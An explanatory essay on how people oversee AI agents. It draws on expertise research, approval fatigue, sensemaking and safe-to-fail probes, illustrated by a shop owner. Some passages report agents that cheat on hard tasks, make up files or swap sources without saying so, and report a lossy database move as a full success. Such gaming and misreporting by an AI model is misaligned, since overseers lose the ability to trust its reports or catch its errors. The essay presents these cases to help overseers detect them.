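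An expert's confidence isn't enough reason to trust a judgement, because a lucky guess and a skilled judgement can feel the same to the person making them. A job title isn't enough either. Auditors, for example, may judge unpaid invoices well and signs of fraud much less well. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and consider it the normal state of professionals. The owner should therefore check the two conditions for each kind of judgement an overseer makes: whether the overseer has had regular cues to judge from and good feedback to learn from.

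When cues are weak, a simple formula is often more accurate than an expert. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in psychology and medicine. Statistical methods beat professionals in 63 of them, did about as well in 65 and did worse in only eight. Formulas can detect faint patterns, and they apply them more consistently than people do. The shop might therefore use a formula to flag suspicious refunds instead of relying on the owner's sense of who is lying. Somebody would still have to check that the formula works, since dishonest customers will change their stories once they learn which details get a refund flagged.

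### Are there regular cues in a complex situation?

These conditions make it hard to recommend experienced judgement in complex situations. If people can trace cause and effect only afterwards, earlier cues may not reliably indicate what an action will do. Years of experience would then produce confidence without skill. The Cynefin framework itself relies on experts mainly in complicated situations rather than complex ones.

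Part of the conflict is over the meaning of "complex". Researchers in naturalistic decision-making also say that their experts work in complex conditions, but they mean time pressure, vague goals and changing circumstances. A situation can have all of these and still contain reliable cues, as in firefighting, which Kahneman and Klein class as fairly regular.

An unfamiliar fire can still contain patterns that firefighters know, such as how smoke and roofs behave. At a burning plastics factory, one commander expected the smoke to turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if his hoses were hitting the source of the fire. When it didn't, he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. His crew then reported that part of the roof felt spongy. Because any roof can feel spongy to a novice, he went up to feel it himself, then ordered everyone off.

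I find this reply convincing for fires, but the study also contains a case where it fails. A tank ruptured at an oil pumping station and sent up flames more than 50 feet high. Fire companies came from six small towns, and none of them had seen a fire like it. The chiefs "stumbled around for two days", then took the third day off to plan. One of them said their heads were "like stone". They compared options at eight of 22 decision points (36%), versus ten of 134 (7%) in all the other incidents.

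The chiefs finally called in consultants who had fought fires of that size and who saw immediately what to do. So the fire did have patterns, but the chiefs hadn't had the practice to learn them. Someone who oversees an agent in a strange situation should probably ask who has seen one like it before, and ask sooner than the chiefs, who waited until about the third day.

Prices are harder to judge than fires because rivals learn from each price cut. Expertise is still possible when opponents adapt, as they do in poker and even warfare, which Kahneman and Klein consider regular enough for skill to develop. But the rules of poker stay fixed, and a player sees the result of a hand within minutes. An owner who makes four big price cuts a year gets only four results, each hard to separate from the effects of the season and the economy.

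The owner could still become good at part of the job. Rival agents may change their prices in a recognisable rhythm when they start to follow a cut, and an owner who had watched this happen a hundred times might spot it within the hour but have no idea where prices will be in December. In complex situations, experience seems more useful for noticing what is happening now than for forecasting how it will end.

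### Can overseers of agents become experts?

An agent's overseer needs consistent cues from both the agent and the world around it. The agent's cues stay consistent only until the company changes the model, the instructions or the tools. An overseer who has learned how a particular model words its reports when it is guessing may have to start again after the next release.

Some of what overseers learn should last longer. Agents from several developers have cheated when they couldn't finish a task honestly, so an unexpectedly quick success on a hard job will probably remain a reason to check the work. Knowledge of the work itself lasts longer still, because someone who knows how order records fit together can spot a bad database move whether an agent or a contractor made it.

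Overseers of AI agents can get plenty of practice. They can watch more runs in a month than a fire commander sees serious fires in a career, and can rehearse many of them on a copy of the shop. The feedback they get is less reliable. A test may catch a coding agent's mistake within seconds, but a security hole can go unnoticed for a year. Some agents also hide their failures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents that couldn't complete a task made up files or substituted other sources without saying so.

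Suppose 1% of the refunds the agent proposes are wrong, and the owner hears about only one wrong refund in ten. If the owner approves 1,000 refunds without checking any, they pay about ten wrong ones and hear about one. From their experience, the agent seems to be wrong 0.1% of the time, and checking seems to be a waste of effort. Like the typhoid doctor, the owner has a record that seems to confirm a bad habit.

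This can be partly fixed. The owner could fully audit a random sample of 100 refunds each month and tell the overseer which of their approvals were wrong. That would make hidden mistakes visible and delayed ones quicker to find. It would do little for pricing, where even an audit often can't establish what caused the result. (Experiments on delayed feedback suggest that people learn badly from it in any case.)

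### What experienced users of coding agents do

The best data on experienced overseers come from Anthropic's studies of its own coding agent, Claude Code. One of these, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), gives the figures behind Digital Watch's account of how users change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, and half of turns last less than about 45 seconds.

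Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. But users who approve automatically also have more occasions to interrupt, so interruptions could rise even if nobody's judgement had improved. Suppose people interrupt only when automatic approval is on, and always in a quarter of those turns. With automatic approval in 20% of sessions, they would interrupt 5% of all turns, and with 40%, they would interrupt 10%. Real users surely interrupt at other times too, but the change in settings could explain much of the rise.

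There are other explanations. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so some users may just have found the setting they wanted. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more help. They are also a selected group. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in mid-February had averaged about five a day.

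Users often interrupt agents for reasons other than preventing harm. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent. In another 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already got enough help. Even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns alone, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. That could be negligence or good sense, since the study doesn't show whether users interrupted when they should have.

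Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) comes closer to measuring whether expertise helps. It covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in that task. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules the program had to enforce.

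Some sessions ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, and what happened next differed by expertise:

| Outcome after trouble | Users rated novice | Users rated expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 4% | 15% |
| At least partial success | 60% | about 80% |
| Abandoned with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

A session counts as a "verified" success if the model classified it as successful and found hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved changes to the code. The comparison adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user worked in software.

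This fits the idea that knowing the work helps people rescue an agent that has gone wrong. Encouragingly, most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate, so an overseer may need a working grasp of the task more than deep expertise.

The result is weaker than the sample size suggests. The model rated expertise and success from the same transcript, so a session that went well could have made the user look like an expert. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent more than the agent corrected the user, which partly depends on how the session went. Experts may also be more likely to run tests and save their work, which leaves the evidence counted as verification. Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards. Above all, finishing a task is different from preventing harm, and a session in which an expert finished a program with a serious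 security hole would still count as a success.

Both studies mostly concern software, which people can test before they release it. The owner can't test a price cut that way, so coding is probably a favourable case for expert oversight.

### Approval fatigue and loss of skill

Even an overseer who starts out as an expert may not stay one. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial plants, where automatic controls had taken over most of the operators' work. The operators still had to watch that the system was working, and step in or call someone more experienced when it wasn't. Stepping in takes the skill to control the plant by hand and the knowledge to diagnose the fault, and people lose skills they don't use. So the better the automation works, the less practice the operator has had by the time it fails. The failures that remain are also likely to be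 the difficult ones.

Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling. In the shop, an owner whose agent has run the checkout smoothly for two years would have to repair it under pressure on a Saturday evening, after two years without practice. An owner who started the shop with the agent already in charge would be worse off. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on Bainbridge's paper, points out that many modern systems were automated from the start, so their operators may have no manual skills to fall back on.

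Bainbridge was writing about operators who had once controlled a plant by hand, and losing that manual skill is different from losing the ability to read a log. Mitchell and colleagues argue that Bainbridge's irony carries over to AI agents, and sum up their case as "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe two related problems, approval fatigue and skill loss. People stop paying attention to what they approve because the agent asks so often, and people who let AI do the work gradually lose the ability to judge it.

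The problem grows with the number of agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster than people can review their actions. Repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, possibly long before any failure reveals it.

A high approval rate does not by itself show approval fatigue. People often cite as evidence a 93% approval rate for an agent's permission requests, a figure given in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. But if 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 93% of them. Distinguishing fatigue from good judgement requires knowing how many bad requests users approved.

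One remedy that Mitchell and colleagues propose would measure this. A company can plant known mistakes, which they call canaries, and check whether the reviewer catches them. If the owner hides 20 wrong refunds among a month's requests and the reviewer approves 16 of them, the reviewer needs a break or more training, whatever their overall approval rate. The planted refunds must not go out. Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results.

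The evidence on skill loss is suggestive but indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite reviews that link heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking, developers' own accounts of losing focus, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. But lower connectivity during an easier task doesn't show a lasting loss of ability, and writing essays is different from overseeing agents. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues are more relevant. In them, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are risky, but the interviews can't show whether the developers would have taken fewer of them before they used agents.

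Most of this evidence is about people who hand their work to AI, so the slogan seems slightly wrong. Overseeing an agent may tire people, but they probably lose their skills because they no longer do the work themselves. An overseer who still does some of the work by hand might therefore keep those skills. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, along with breaks, rotation between tasks and asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's.

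Some of Anthropic's figures are better than one might expect if overseers were rapidly losing their skills. Anthropic reported in February that, among its own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. In the June study, success rates in sessions that produced code rose over seven months. But the models and the product improved during the same period, which could easily hide a decline in users' skills. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code also fell from 33% to 19%, which is welcome but may mean that people get less of the practice they will need when an agent breaks something it can't repair.

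Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions as a plan unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The February study gives the objection some support, since it shows that users change how they supervise, but it doesn't show that they catch more mistakes.

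When agents behave better, reviewers need less vigilance on an average day, but they get less practice at recognizing failures because they see fewer of them. It is also hard to stay alert for rare failures.

Nobody seems to have run the study that would settle how much skill overseers lose. Such a study would follow overseers for a year or more, have some of them do part of the work by hand, and regularly test them all on planted mistakes and on tasks without an agent. Until then, the owner could spend a morning each month running the shop without the agent, and occasionally break the copy of the shop deliberately and repair it. That would maintain the skills needed for refunds and the database, but it can't teach anyone how rivals will respond to a price, because the copy has no rivals.

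## Making sense of what an agent is doing

Sensemaking is the work of building and revising an account of events. A fire commander who recognises a type of fire knows roughly what to do about it, but the chiefs at the burning oil tank did not recognise what they saw, so they had to work out what they were facing before they could decide what to do. Overseers of AI agents will often be in the same position, because the agents are new and keep changing.

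### Sensemaking, situation awareness and explanation

Situation awareness is knowing the current state of things. In the standard theory, by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, it has three levels: perceiving the relevant cues, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to AI agents. A shop owner with good situation awareness knows that the shop has 12 kettles left and will probably sell out by Thursday. Sensemaking is how the owner reaches that understanding and repairs it when something doesn't fit, such as all 12 kettles selling in ten minutes.

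An explanation is an agent's account of its own behaviour. The agent might report that it cut a price because a rival had cut theirs. The owner still has to decide whether that is true and whether it accounts for everything else they can see.

A company that wants better oversight can easily buy the wrong tool. A dashboard improves awareness only of what its designers chose to display, which may not include what has just gone wrong.

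### The fire at Mann Gulch

*The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993) is the most famous account of a failure of sensemaking. On 5 August 1949, fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote places, landed at Mann Gulch and joined a ranger already there. The spotters on their plane had expected a "10:00 fire", one the crew would have under control by ten the next morning.

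The fire was much worse than that, but the crew usually had some reason to think otherwise. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, stopped to eat, and another man took photographs. Weick thinks the crew took these as signs that the fire couldn't be serious, even though they could sense that it was.

Shortly after 5:40 p.m., Dodge saw that the fire had crossed the gulch 200 yards ahead. He turned the crew around and led them up a steep slope of tall grass, with 30-foot flames behind them moving at about seven miles an hour. He told them to drop their tools. Then he lit a second fire in front of them and ordered them to lie down in its ashes, where there would be nothing left to burn, but nobody obeyed. Dodge survived in the ashes and two others escaped over the ridge, but 13 men died.

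Weick argues that the crew's understanding and their organisation collapsed together. Dodge had left his deputy, who was more used to passing on orders than giving them, in charge for a while, and the line had spread out. The order to drop their tools then took away what made them a fire crew. When Dodge gave the order that could have saved them, they no longer heard it as an order. On this view, the men had stopped understanding what was happening, so they had no options to choose between.

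The evidence for this story is better on what the men did than on what they thought. Weick took his facts from Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*. Maclean took the two surviving crew members back to the gulch and worked with mathematicians who ran models of the fire in reverse. But he started nearly 28 years after the fire, when Dodge was already dead, and a member of the official inquiry had persuaded witnesses to change their testimony about the timing. Maclean's work also couldn't establish what the 13 men who died had thought about Dodge eating his supper.

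In *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), a critic worries that so much theory and practical advice rests on an analysis that may be empirically wrong. Researchers still build on that analysis. For example, *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill* (Parrish, Clark and Holloway, 2020) uses it to examine the deaths of 19 firefighters in Arizona in 2013.

A simpler possible explanation is that by the end the crew understood the fire but didn't know that lying down in ashes could save them. Running also made some sense, since two of the men who ran lived. Firefighters have since learned to light escape fires, so part of the remedy was a technique people could teach in advance. The lesson for overseers that depends least on guessing the men's thoughts concerns the label the crew arrived with, which came from people who had only seen the fire from the air.

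### Frames, and how people keep or replace them

Gary Klein's version of sensemaking is more detailed. In *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006) offered it as a general theory that might help people design intelligent systems. It centres on the frame, which is the story, map or explanation that determines which facts a person notices and how they fit together. In *FOCUS*, Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007) define sensemaking as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. For example, a driver who thinks they are on Mill Road will look for that road's church and may mistake a chapel for it.

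Sieck and colleagues list six things people do with frames: elaborate, question, preserve, compare, seek and replace them. The shop's database move can illustrate all six.

Suppose the agent moves the order records overnight and reports in the morning that it copied and checked every order without errors. The owner starts with the frame that the move went well. They **elaborate** it by reading the log, which shows the agent copying orders in batches and retrying two that failed.

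Then the owner notices things that don't fit the frame, and **preserves** it by explaining them away. The move took 20 minutes, although the rehearsal took 50, and the owner supposes that the servers are less busy at night. The new database takes up less space than the old one, so perhaps it compresses records better. A customer can't find an order from years ago, and the owner supposes that she used a different email address.

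Each of these explanations is reasonable, but the owner should grow more worried with each surprise. Suppose they were initially 95% sure that the move went well, which is odds of 19 to 1, and that each surprise is four times as likely after a bad move as after a good one. One surprise changes the odds to 19 to 4, or about 83%. If the surprises are independent pieces of evidence, three change the odds to 19 to 64, or about 23%. An owner who explains away each surprise and goes back to being 95% sure before the next one will never notice that the move probably failed.

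To **question** the frame, the owner asks what else should be true if the move went well. The old and new databases should hold the same number of orders for each year. The owner counts them and finds that the new database has none from before 2022. They can now **compare** two explanations, that the agent left those orders out deliberately because the shop no longer needs them, or that it lost them. The agent's instructions were to move everything, so the owner **replaces** the original frame. The agent had discarded every order with an old date format and then checked only the orders that remained. Under the new frame, the most important line in the log is one about "normalising the input", which the owner had skipped. If neither explanation had fitted, the owner would have had to **seek** a new frame with nothing to start from, like the chiefs at the oil fire.

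Preserving a frame is sometimes reasonable. Logs contain many harmless oddities, and an owner can't investigate them all. But a good explanation for an anomaly can usually be checked. If the servers really were quiet that night, other jobs should have run faster too.

Sieck and colleagues tested how people make sense of a situation by giving 12 US Army specialists, six experts and six novices, a series of 11 to 17 short reports based on real peacekeeping incidents in Bosnia. In one scenario, a neglected sewage problem causes cholera in a refugee camp, and people who leave carry it to a second camp. All the participants looked for connections between reports, including irrelevant ones. Over the three-year project, the researchers found that experts tried harder to understand a situation before choosing what to do, and asked better questions about evidence that didn't fit. Even experts rarely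 had a complete model of a complex situation, and relied instead on fragments such as rules of thumb and local links between cause and effect.

That last finding is encouraging for overseers, who will never understand everything an agent does. But the study had only 12 participants, and they didn't all complete the same scenarios. It also describes how people make sense of events and doesn't show that people who learn the model catch more mistakes.

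### Noticing weak signals

A surprise is useful only if somebody notices it early enough. Klein, Snowden and Chew Lock Pin use the term "anticipatory thinking" for noticing early signs of trouble and preparing for what they might lead to. This kind of thinking doesn't require a forecast. The shop's owner can't predict a price war, but they can decide in advance that two rivals matching a price cut within an hour would be a warning, and have a response ready.

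The three researchers and Cheryl Ann Teh tested ways to improve this in Singapore and reported the results in a chapter of *Thinking about the Future* (edited by Tan and Hoo, 2008). They prefer "anticipatory" to "predictive" because prediction implies "a level of omniscience that does not usually exist".

The participants were seven groups of four or five people from military and homeland security agencies. Four groups planned a military operation, and three assessed a possible terrorist attack from a stream of reports, some of them wrong or irrelevant. Both tasks took about three hours, and both were "garden paths", in which the obvious reading of the evidence was wrong but a few weak signals pointed to the right one. After the groups had worked for a while, the researchers introduced several methods:

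| Method | What people do |
|---|---|
| Crystal Ball | A facilitator tells the group that its information is right but its assessment is wrong, and the group looks for another assessment that fits |
| Ritualised Dissent | A spokesperson presents the group's ideas to other people, then turns round and listens in silence while they attack them |
| Future Backwards | The group works back from the present through past turning points, then does the same from an impossibly good future and an impossibly bad one |
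| Attractors and Barriers | The group describes what draws events towards an outcome and what blocks them, without predicting the outcome |
| Calibration | Facilitators interrupt the task and ask each person the same questions about goals, worries and threats |

Stories that 34 participants wrote privately during the exercise showed that about half the members of a group had typically noticed the weak signals early, and one person had worked out the enemy's intentions by the end of the first run. The groups either dismissed these signals or never mentioned them. So their main problem was getting what individual members already knew into the plan.

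Snowden and colleagues report that the methods helped. After the Crystal Ball, for example, people working on the terrorism task picked out Singapore's National Day as the critical date. After Ritualised Dissent, two teams revised their plans to allow for surprises. But another team rejected everything a panel of senior experts told it and left believing that the panel had endorsed its plan. One of the team's members had nearly worked out the right answer.

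This is weaker evidence that the methods work than that the problem exists. The researchers mostly compared each group with itself earlier in the task, when it had seen less information, so some of the improvement might have happened without the methods. Groups used several methods in one session, which makes it hard to tell which ones worked. Staff from the companies that supplied the methods made many of the observations. One of the few numerical measures was how well team members' pictures of the situation matched. Five teams improved slightly on it and two got worse. If improving and getting worse were equally likely, five or more of the seven teams would improve about 23% of the time by chance.

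The design also favoured the Crystal Ball, because telling a group that its assessment is wrong will usually help when the researchers have built the task to make the first assessment wrong. Nobody measured how often the method would lead a group to abandon a correct assessment. This matters for oversight because people would soon ignore an overseer who raised the alarm over every odd line in a log.

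Even so, if several people oversee an agent, it seems worth the small effort to have each of them write down what worries them before they discuss it.

### Two finished results from a biology laboratory

The Singapore groups at least had signals to notice. Passi and Singh's laboratory study, published by the research organisation Data & Society in July 2026, describes results that looked fine.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory normally calculates an average for each fly and then averages the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The lead researcher, whom the report calls Ryo, described the answer as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

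For example, suppose five flies move at 4, 9, 12, 15 and 20 millimetres per second. Their average speed is 12, so an agent that used only the third fly would get exactly the right answer. With any other fly, it would be off by 3 or 8. Checking only the answer can't distinguish a good method from a lucky choice, and using the third fly again may give a wrong answer for the next set.

The other case is a recurring error. Agents had to label each video frame by whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that passes data between the two without adjusting for this will shift every label by one frame, but the code will still run without errors and the graph will look plausible.

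Ryo has a quick check for this kind of task. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the two lines on the graph don't alternate, something has already gone wrong. The check is useful, but it can miss shifted labels, because the lines still alternate. To catch those, somebody would have to compare a few frames in which the leg is visibly lifting with their labels.

These cases don't fit the data and frame model well, because in that model a surprise usually starts the process. Nothing surprising happened here until people looked at how the agent had done the work. Overseers therefore can't wait for anomalies and have to examine the method behind some of the results that look right.

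Making sense of what an agent is doing can take a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about presidents' birthplaces. The record was 7,230 words long.

Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight needs four things:

- **Knowledge** of what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and how its controls work.
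- **Observation** of its intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its output.
- **Control** over what it may use and do.
- **Intervention** in time to prevent or repair the damage.

They say the companies whose agents they observed concentrate on intervention and neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did. The list overlaps with the Dagstuhl conditions, but it separates knowing how an agent works from seeing what it is doing now. In the fly case, the scientists knew the right method and could have rerun the task at any time, but they had no reason to until they reviewed the agent's steps. The Dagstuhl conditions also include the overseer's self-control and motivation, which this list leaves out.

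Evidence from a single laboratory can show that such failures happen and how people find them, but not how common they are. Passi and Singh also don't report the number of runs in which the agent did everything properly. The laboratory was testing agents, so its staff were looking for faults, and an ordinary user might have accepted the fly result and moved on. The fly result still shows that, in any setting, a check that looks only at answers can pass a bad method that happens to give a good one.

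### Proposals for shared awareness and open premises

Two proposals from early 2026 are meant to make it easier to understand what an agent is doing by showing more of what it expects and assumes, but nobody has reported testing either.

Lou and colleagues start from team situation awareness, the idea that people work well together when they perceive, understand and expect roughly the same things. Talking usually brings human teammates closer to this shared view. The researchers think it may fail to do so with an agent, because the agent can revise its plan faster than a person can follow, and a small early misunderstanding can affect every later step. If the two agree quickly, the person may only have accepted the agent's first version of the task.

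"Projection congruence" is a proposed measure of how far the person and the agent expect the same future and give its goals the same weight. For example, a shop owner and the agent that sets the shop's prices may agree that the shop's kettle costs £40 and a rival's costs £38. But the owner expects a short sale, while the agent plans to keep cutting the price until the shop has won back its customers. The owner could discover this disagreement by asking the agent about next week's price, but not by reading a summary of current prices.

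Lou and colleagues also warn of "oversight decoupling", in which people and the agent share an accurate picture of the task, but the people can't see how the agent's way of making decisions has changed. They suggest that a person should authorise the agent again before it goes beyond the original task, commits resources irreversibly or delegates work. These suggestions are sensible, but the paper is a commentary that poses 20 research questions and presents no data. Measuring what an agent expects is also hard, because the easiest method relies on the agent's own account.

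*From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, 2026) proposes that assistants state the premises behind their recommendations so that people can challenge them. Software outside the model would store each premise and mark it as draft, contested, committed or rejected. If an action depended on a premise that nobody had committed to, the software would block the action unless the human expert overrode the block and accepted a recorded risk.

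In Jain's hypothetical example, a physics teacher plans to move a student on to harder material after the student scores 85% on routine drills. But the student can't explain why the forces in Newton's third law are equal and opposite. The plan depends on an unstated premise that a high drill score shows understanding. The assistant marks this premise as contested and suggests that the teacher ask the student to teach the idea back before deciding.

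Jain argues that when a model justifies a decision on request, the justification may persuade people but leaves no record of what the decision actually depended on or what evidence supported it. He makes three testable predictions: compared with ordinary assistants, his system would help people reach equally good decisions sooner, trust the assistant more appropriately and reopen fewer settled questions.

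The proposal suits the database move well, because somebody can check the premise "The new database contains every order" before the owner deletes the old one. It suits pricing less well, because nobody can establish beforehand that rivals won't follow a price cut. The software would either block every price change or ask for an override each time, and the owner would soon be approving overrides by reflex. The system would also miss any premise that neither the expert nor the assistant had thought of, so nobody could contest it.

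### When the agent supplies the frame

An overseer rarely starts without an existing explanation of what happened. After the database move, the owner first reads the agent's own summary, which is fluent and accounts for everything it mentions. This raises a serious objection to relying on human sensemaking at all. If the agent understands the log better than the owner does, the owner will mostly adopt the agent's account of events and do all the questioning and comparing within the agent's framing.

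People accept frames from those who know more. A driver may accept a mechanic's explanation of why the engine knocks, for example, but can also hear whether the knocking stops and ask another garage. The agent's summary needs similar checks, especially because people tend to treat fluency as a sign of competence, as Lou and colleagues point out. Passi and Singh add that a model's written account of its reasoning can be incomplete or wrong, so it makes poor evidence for an audit.

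Evidence is more useful the more different it would look if the frame were false. Suppose the agent reports success after 98% of good database moves and 90% of bad ones, because it usually doesn't realise that it has lost data. An owner who was 95% sure that a move was good before reading the report should be only about 95.4% sure afterwards. Now suppose a separate count of orders by year matches after 98% of good moves but only 5% of bad ones. A match should raise the owner's confidence from 95% to about 99.7%, and a mismatch should lower it to about 29%.

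Good evidence must also come from a source the agent can't influence. For the shop, that might be the payment company's statement, complaints sent directly to the owner, or 20 old orders the owner picks and looks up by hand. But independence alone isn't enough. The biologists' test of the final answer was independent of the agent, yet it gave the same result for a good method and a lucky one.

A second AI model can help if it works from the raw records instead of the first agent's summary. But it may still share the first agent's blind spots. Zietsman's models, for example, all missed the same medical coding error.

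The agent can also help the owner look for other frames. The owner could try a version of the Crystal Ball, telling the agent that its account is wrong and asking what else would fit the records. Some of the answers would be nonsense, but that does little harm if the owner checks each one against outside evidence.

Such evidence may not exist for pricing, because even outside records can't show why sales fell after a price change. The owner can then get better evidence only by making a small change and watching what happens.

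## Probes that are safe to fail

The Cynefin framework recommends using small interventions, called probes, to learn how a complex situation responds. A probe is safe to fail if people can tolerate its worst outcome, will notice it in time and can recover from it. For example, the shop's owner might cut the price of one kettle for two weeks to see what rivals do, after setting a minimum price and a date to restore the old one.

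### How a probe differs from other trials

The same 5% price cut can belong to several kinds of trial, depending on what the owner already knows.

When the owner checks that a £40 kettle now costs £38, they are testing against an answer known in advance, but nobody has such an answer for what rivals will do.

Conversational Leadership's *safe to fail probes* distinguishes probes from starting small with a solution that somebody has already chosen. People who probe don't know what will work, so they try several different approaches at once. If the owner has already decided to cut every price by 5% and starts with kettles, the kettle cut is a pilot. The owner will probably try to rescue the plan if the pilot goes badly, but could drop one of four probes without much regret.

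A randomised comparison assigns customers or products by chance to the old price or the new one, so any large difference in the results is probably due to the price. A probe can use random assignment but doesn't have to, and random assignment doesn't make a trial safe. For example, giving a faulty checkout to a random half of all customers would show the fault's effect clearly, but the owner would lose a lot of money.

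In plain trial and error, the owner cuts a price and tries something else if it goes badly, without first deciding how much they can lose or what counts as going badly.

### Probing the agent and probing the market

An overseer can probe an agent to learn how it behaves, for example by letting it set the prices of five products for a month. The agent can also run its own probes of the world, such as cutting a price to see whether rivals follow. If both happen at once and profits fall, the overseer can't easily tell whether the agent chose badly or the rivals reacted unexpectedly. It is better to learn about the market first, using prices the overseer has chosen, and then give the agent more freedom.

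Agents may also be poor at running their own probes. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had 50 chances to hand work to one of two other agents, one of which was better. Over 30 runs, agents tended to settle on one partner within the first few rounds, often the worse one. The better partner was usually found by a standard algorithm that occasionally tries the less-used option.

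In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 100 steps to explore simulated environments, such as a household, with no task to complete. Many stopped early or kept returning to the same few objects. Agents trained to explore found more and did better on later tasks. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) suggests that agents explore poorly because developers usually train them to finish a task in as few steps as possible. The strongest Claude model that Ye and colleagues tested was Opus 4.5, and newer models may explore better. Still, an owner who tells an agent to "experiment with prices" should probably say how long to keep experimenting.

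Agents can gain a lot from checking again when something goes wrong. *AquaMend* (2026) describes a method for embodied agents, such as robots, that have acted on a false belief about their surroundings. The agent rechecks doubtful beliefs and undoes actions only under certain conditions. The agent recovered in 99.9% of 4,900 test episodes, compared with 25% for an agent that only retried and 20% for one that only undid its actions. In another 1,200 episodes, where some corrections required undoing an irreversible action, the method succeeded half the time and had to escalate the problem the other half.

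### How to run a set of probes

Suppose the shop's kettle sales are falling and nobody knows why. *Safe to fail probes*, a guide on the Cynefin wiki, begins with three questions. What can people change? Which of those changes have effects they can watch? And which of those can they easily extend if they succeed or dampen if they fail? The owner could change suppliers, but would wait months to see the result. They can change prices and delivery charges in minutes, see the effect on sales the same day, and restore the old prices and charges if sales get worse.

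Each person with a plausible idea then turns it into a small experiment. In The Cynefin Company's *Safe-fail probes* (2007), Snowden recommends doing this before opinions harden, and he doesn't require an experiment to prove the idea behind it. The owner thinks the kettles cost too much, an assistant blames the delivery charge, and the agent suggests that customers take a low price as a sign of poor quality. Two of these ideas contradict each other, which Snowden would welcome. For two weeks, the shop tries all three on different kettles that each cost £40:

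| Kettle | Change | Idea behind it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Price falls to £38 | The price is too high |
| B | Delivery becomes free | The delivery charge puts people off |
| C | Price rises to £42 | A low price suggests poor quality |
| D | None | Comparison |

The owner then limits the possible loss. The shop sells 30 of kettle A a week and makes £12 on each, or £360 a week. If the price can't go below the £28 the shop pays for the kettle, a price war could wipe out that profit but not push it below zero. The shop can therefore lose at most £720 of profit on the kettle over two weeks. This assumes that the damage ends with the trial and stays with one kettle, but rivals may keep their prices low for longer or cut prices on other products.

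Unless the owner also names the signs of success and failure beforehand, they could excuse any result. The Canada School of Public Service advises people to prepare ways to amplify success and dampen failure before they experiment, which is hard to do without some idea of what each would look like. Snowden, however, wrote that he would delete this rule when another practitioner proposed it, although he insists that people must be able to observe the outcome. His objection is reasonable, because a probe may reveal something useful that nobody thought to measure.

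The two positions are compatible if the owner decides in advance which signs will end a probe and which result will justify extending it, and also keeps looking for surprises. At £38, the shop makes £10 on kettle A, so it has to sell more than 36 of them a week to earn more than before. The owner can write down that they will consider extending the price cut if the shop sells more than 72 in two weeks, and will end it at once if two rivals match the new price within a day.

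Even then, a probe can pass by luck. If kettle sales are independent and average 30 a week, the shop will sell more than 72 kettles in about 6% of two-week periods without any change. If each of the three probes has that chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.94³, or about 17%. The owner should therefore repeat a successful probe before extending it to the whole shop.

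*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends that every limited release have an explicit stop condition and an explicit authority to stop it. In the shop, that authority is one named person who is awake when rivals are likely to react. The paper also advises against letting an agent change itself during the trial. If the agent rewrites its own pricing instructions on day five, the owner no longer knows which version produced the results.

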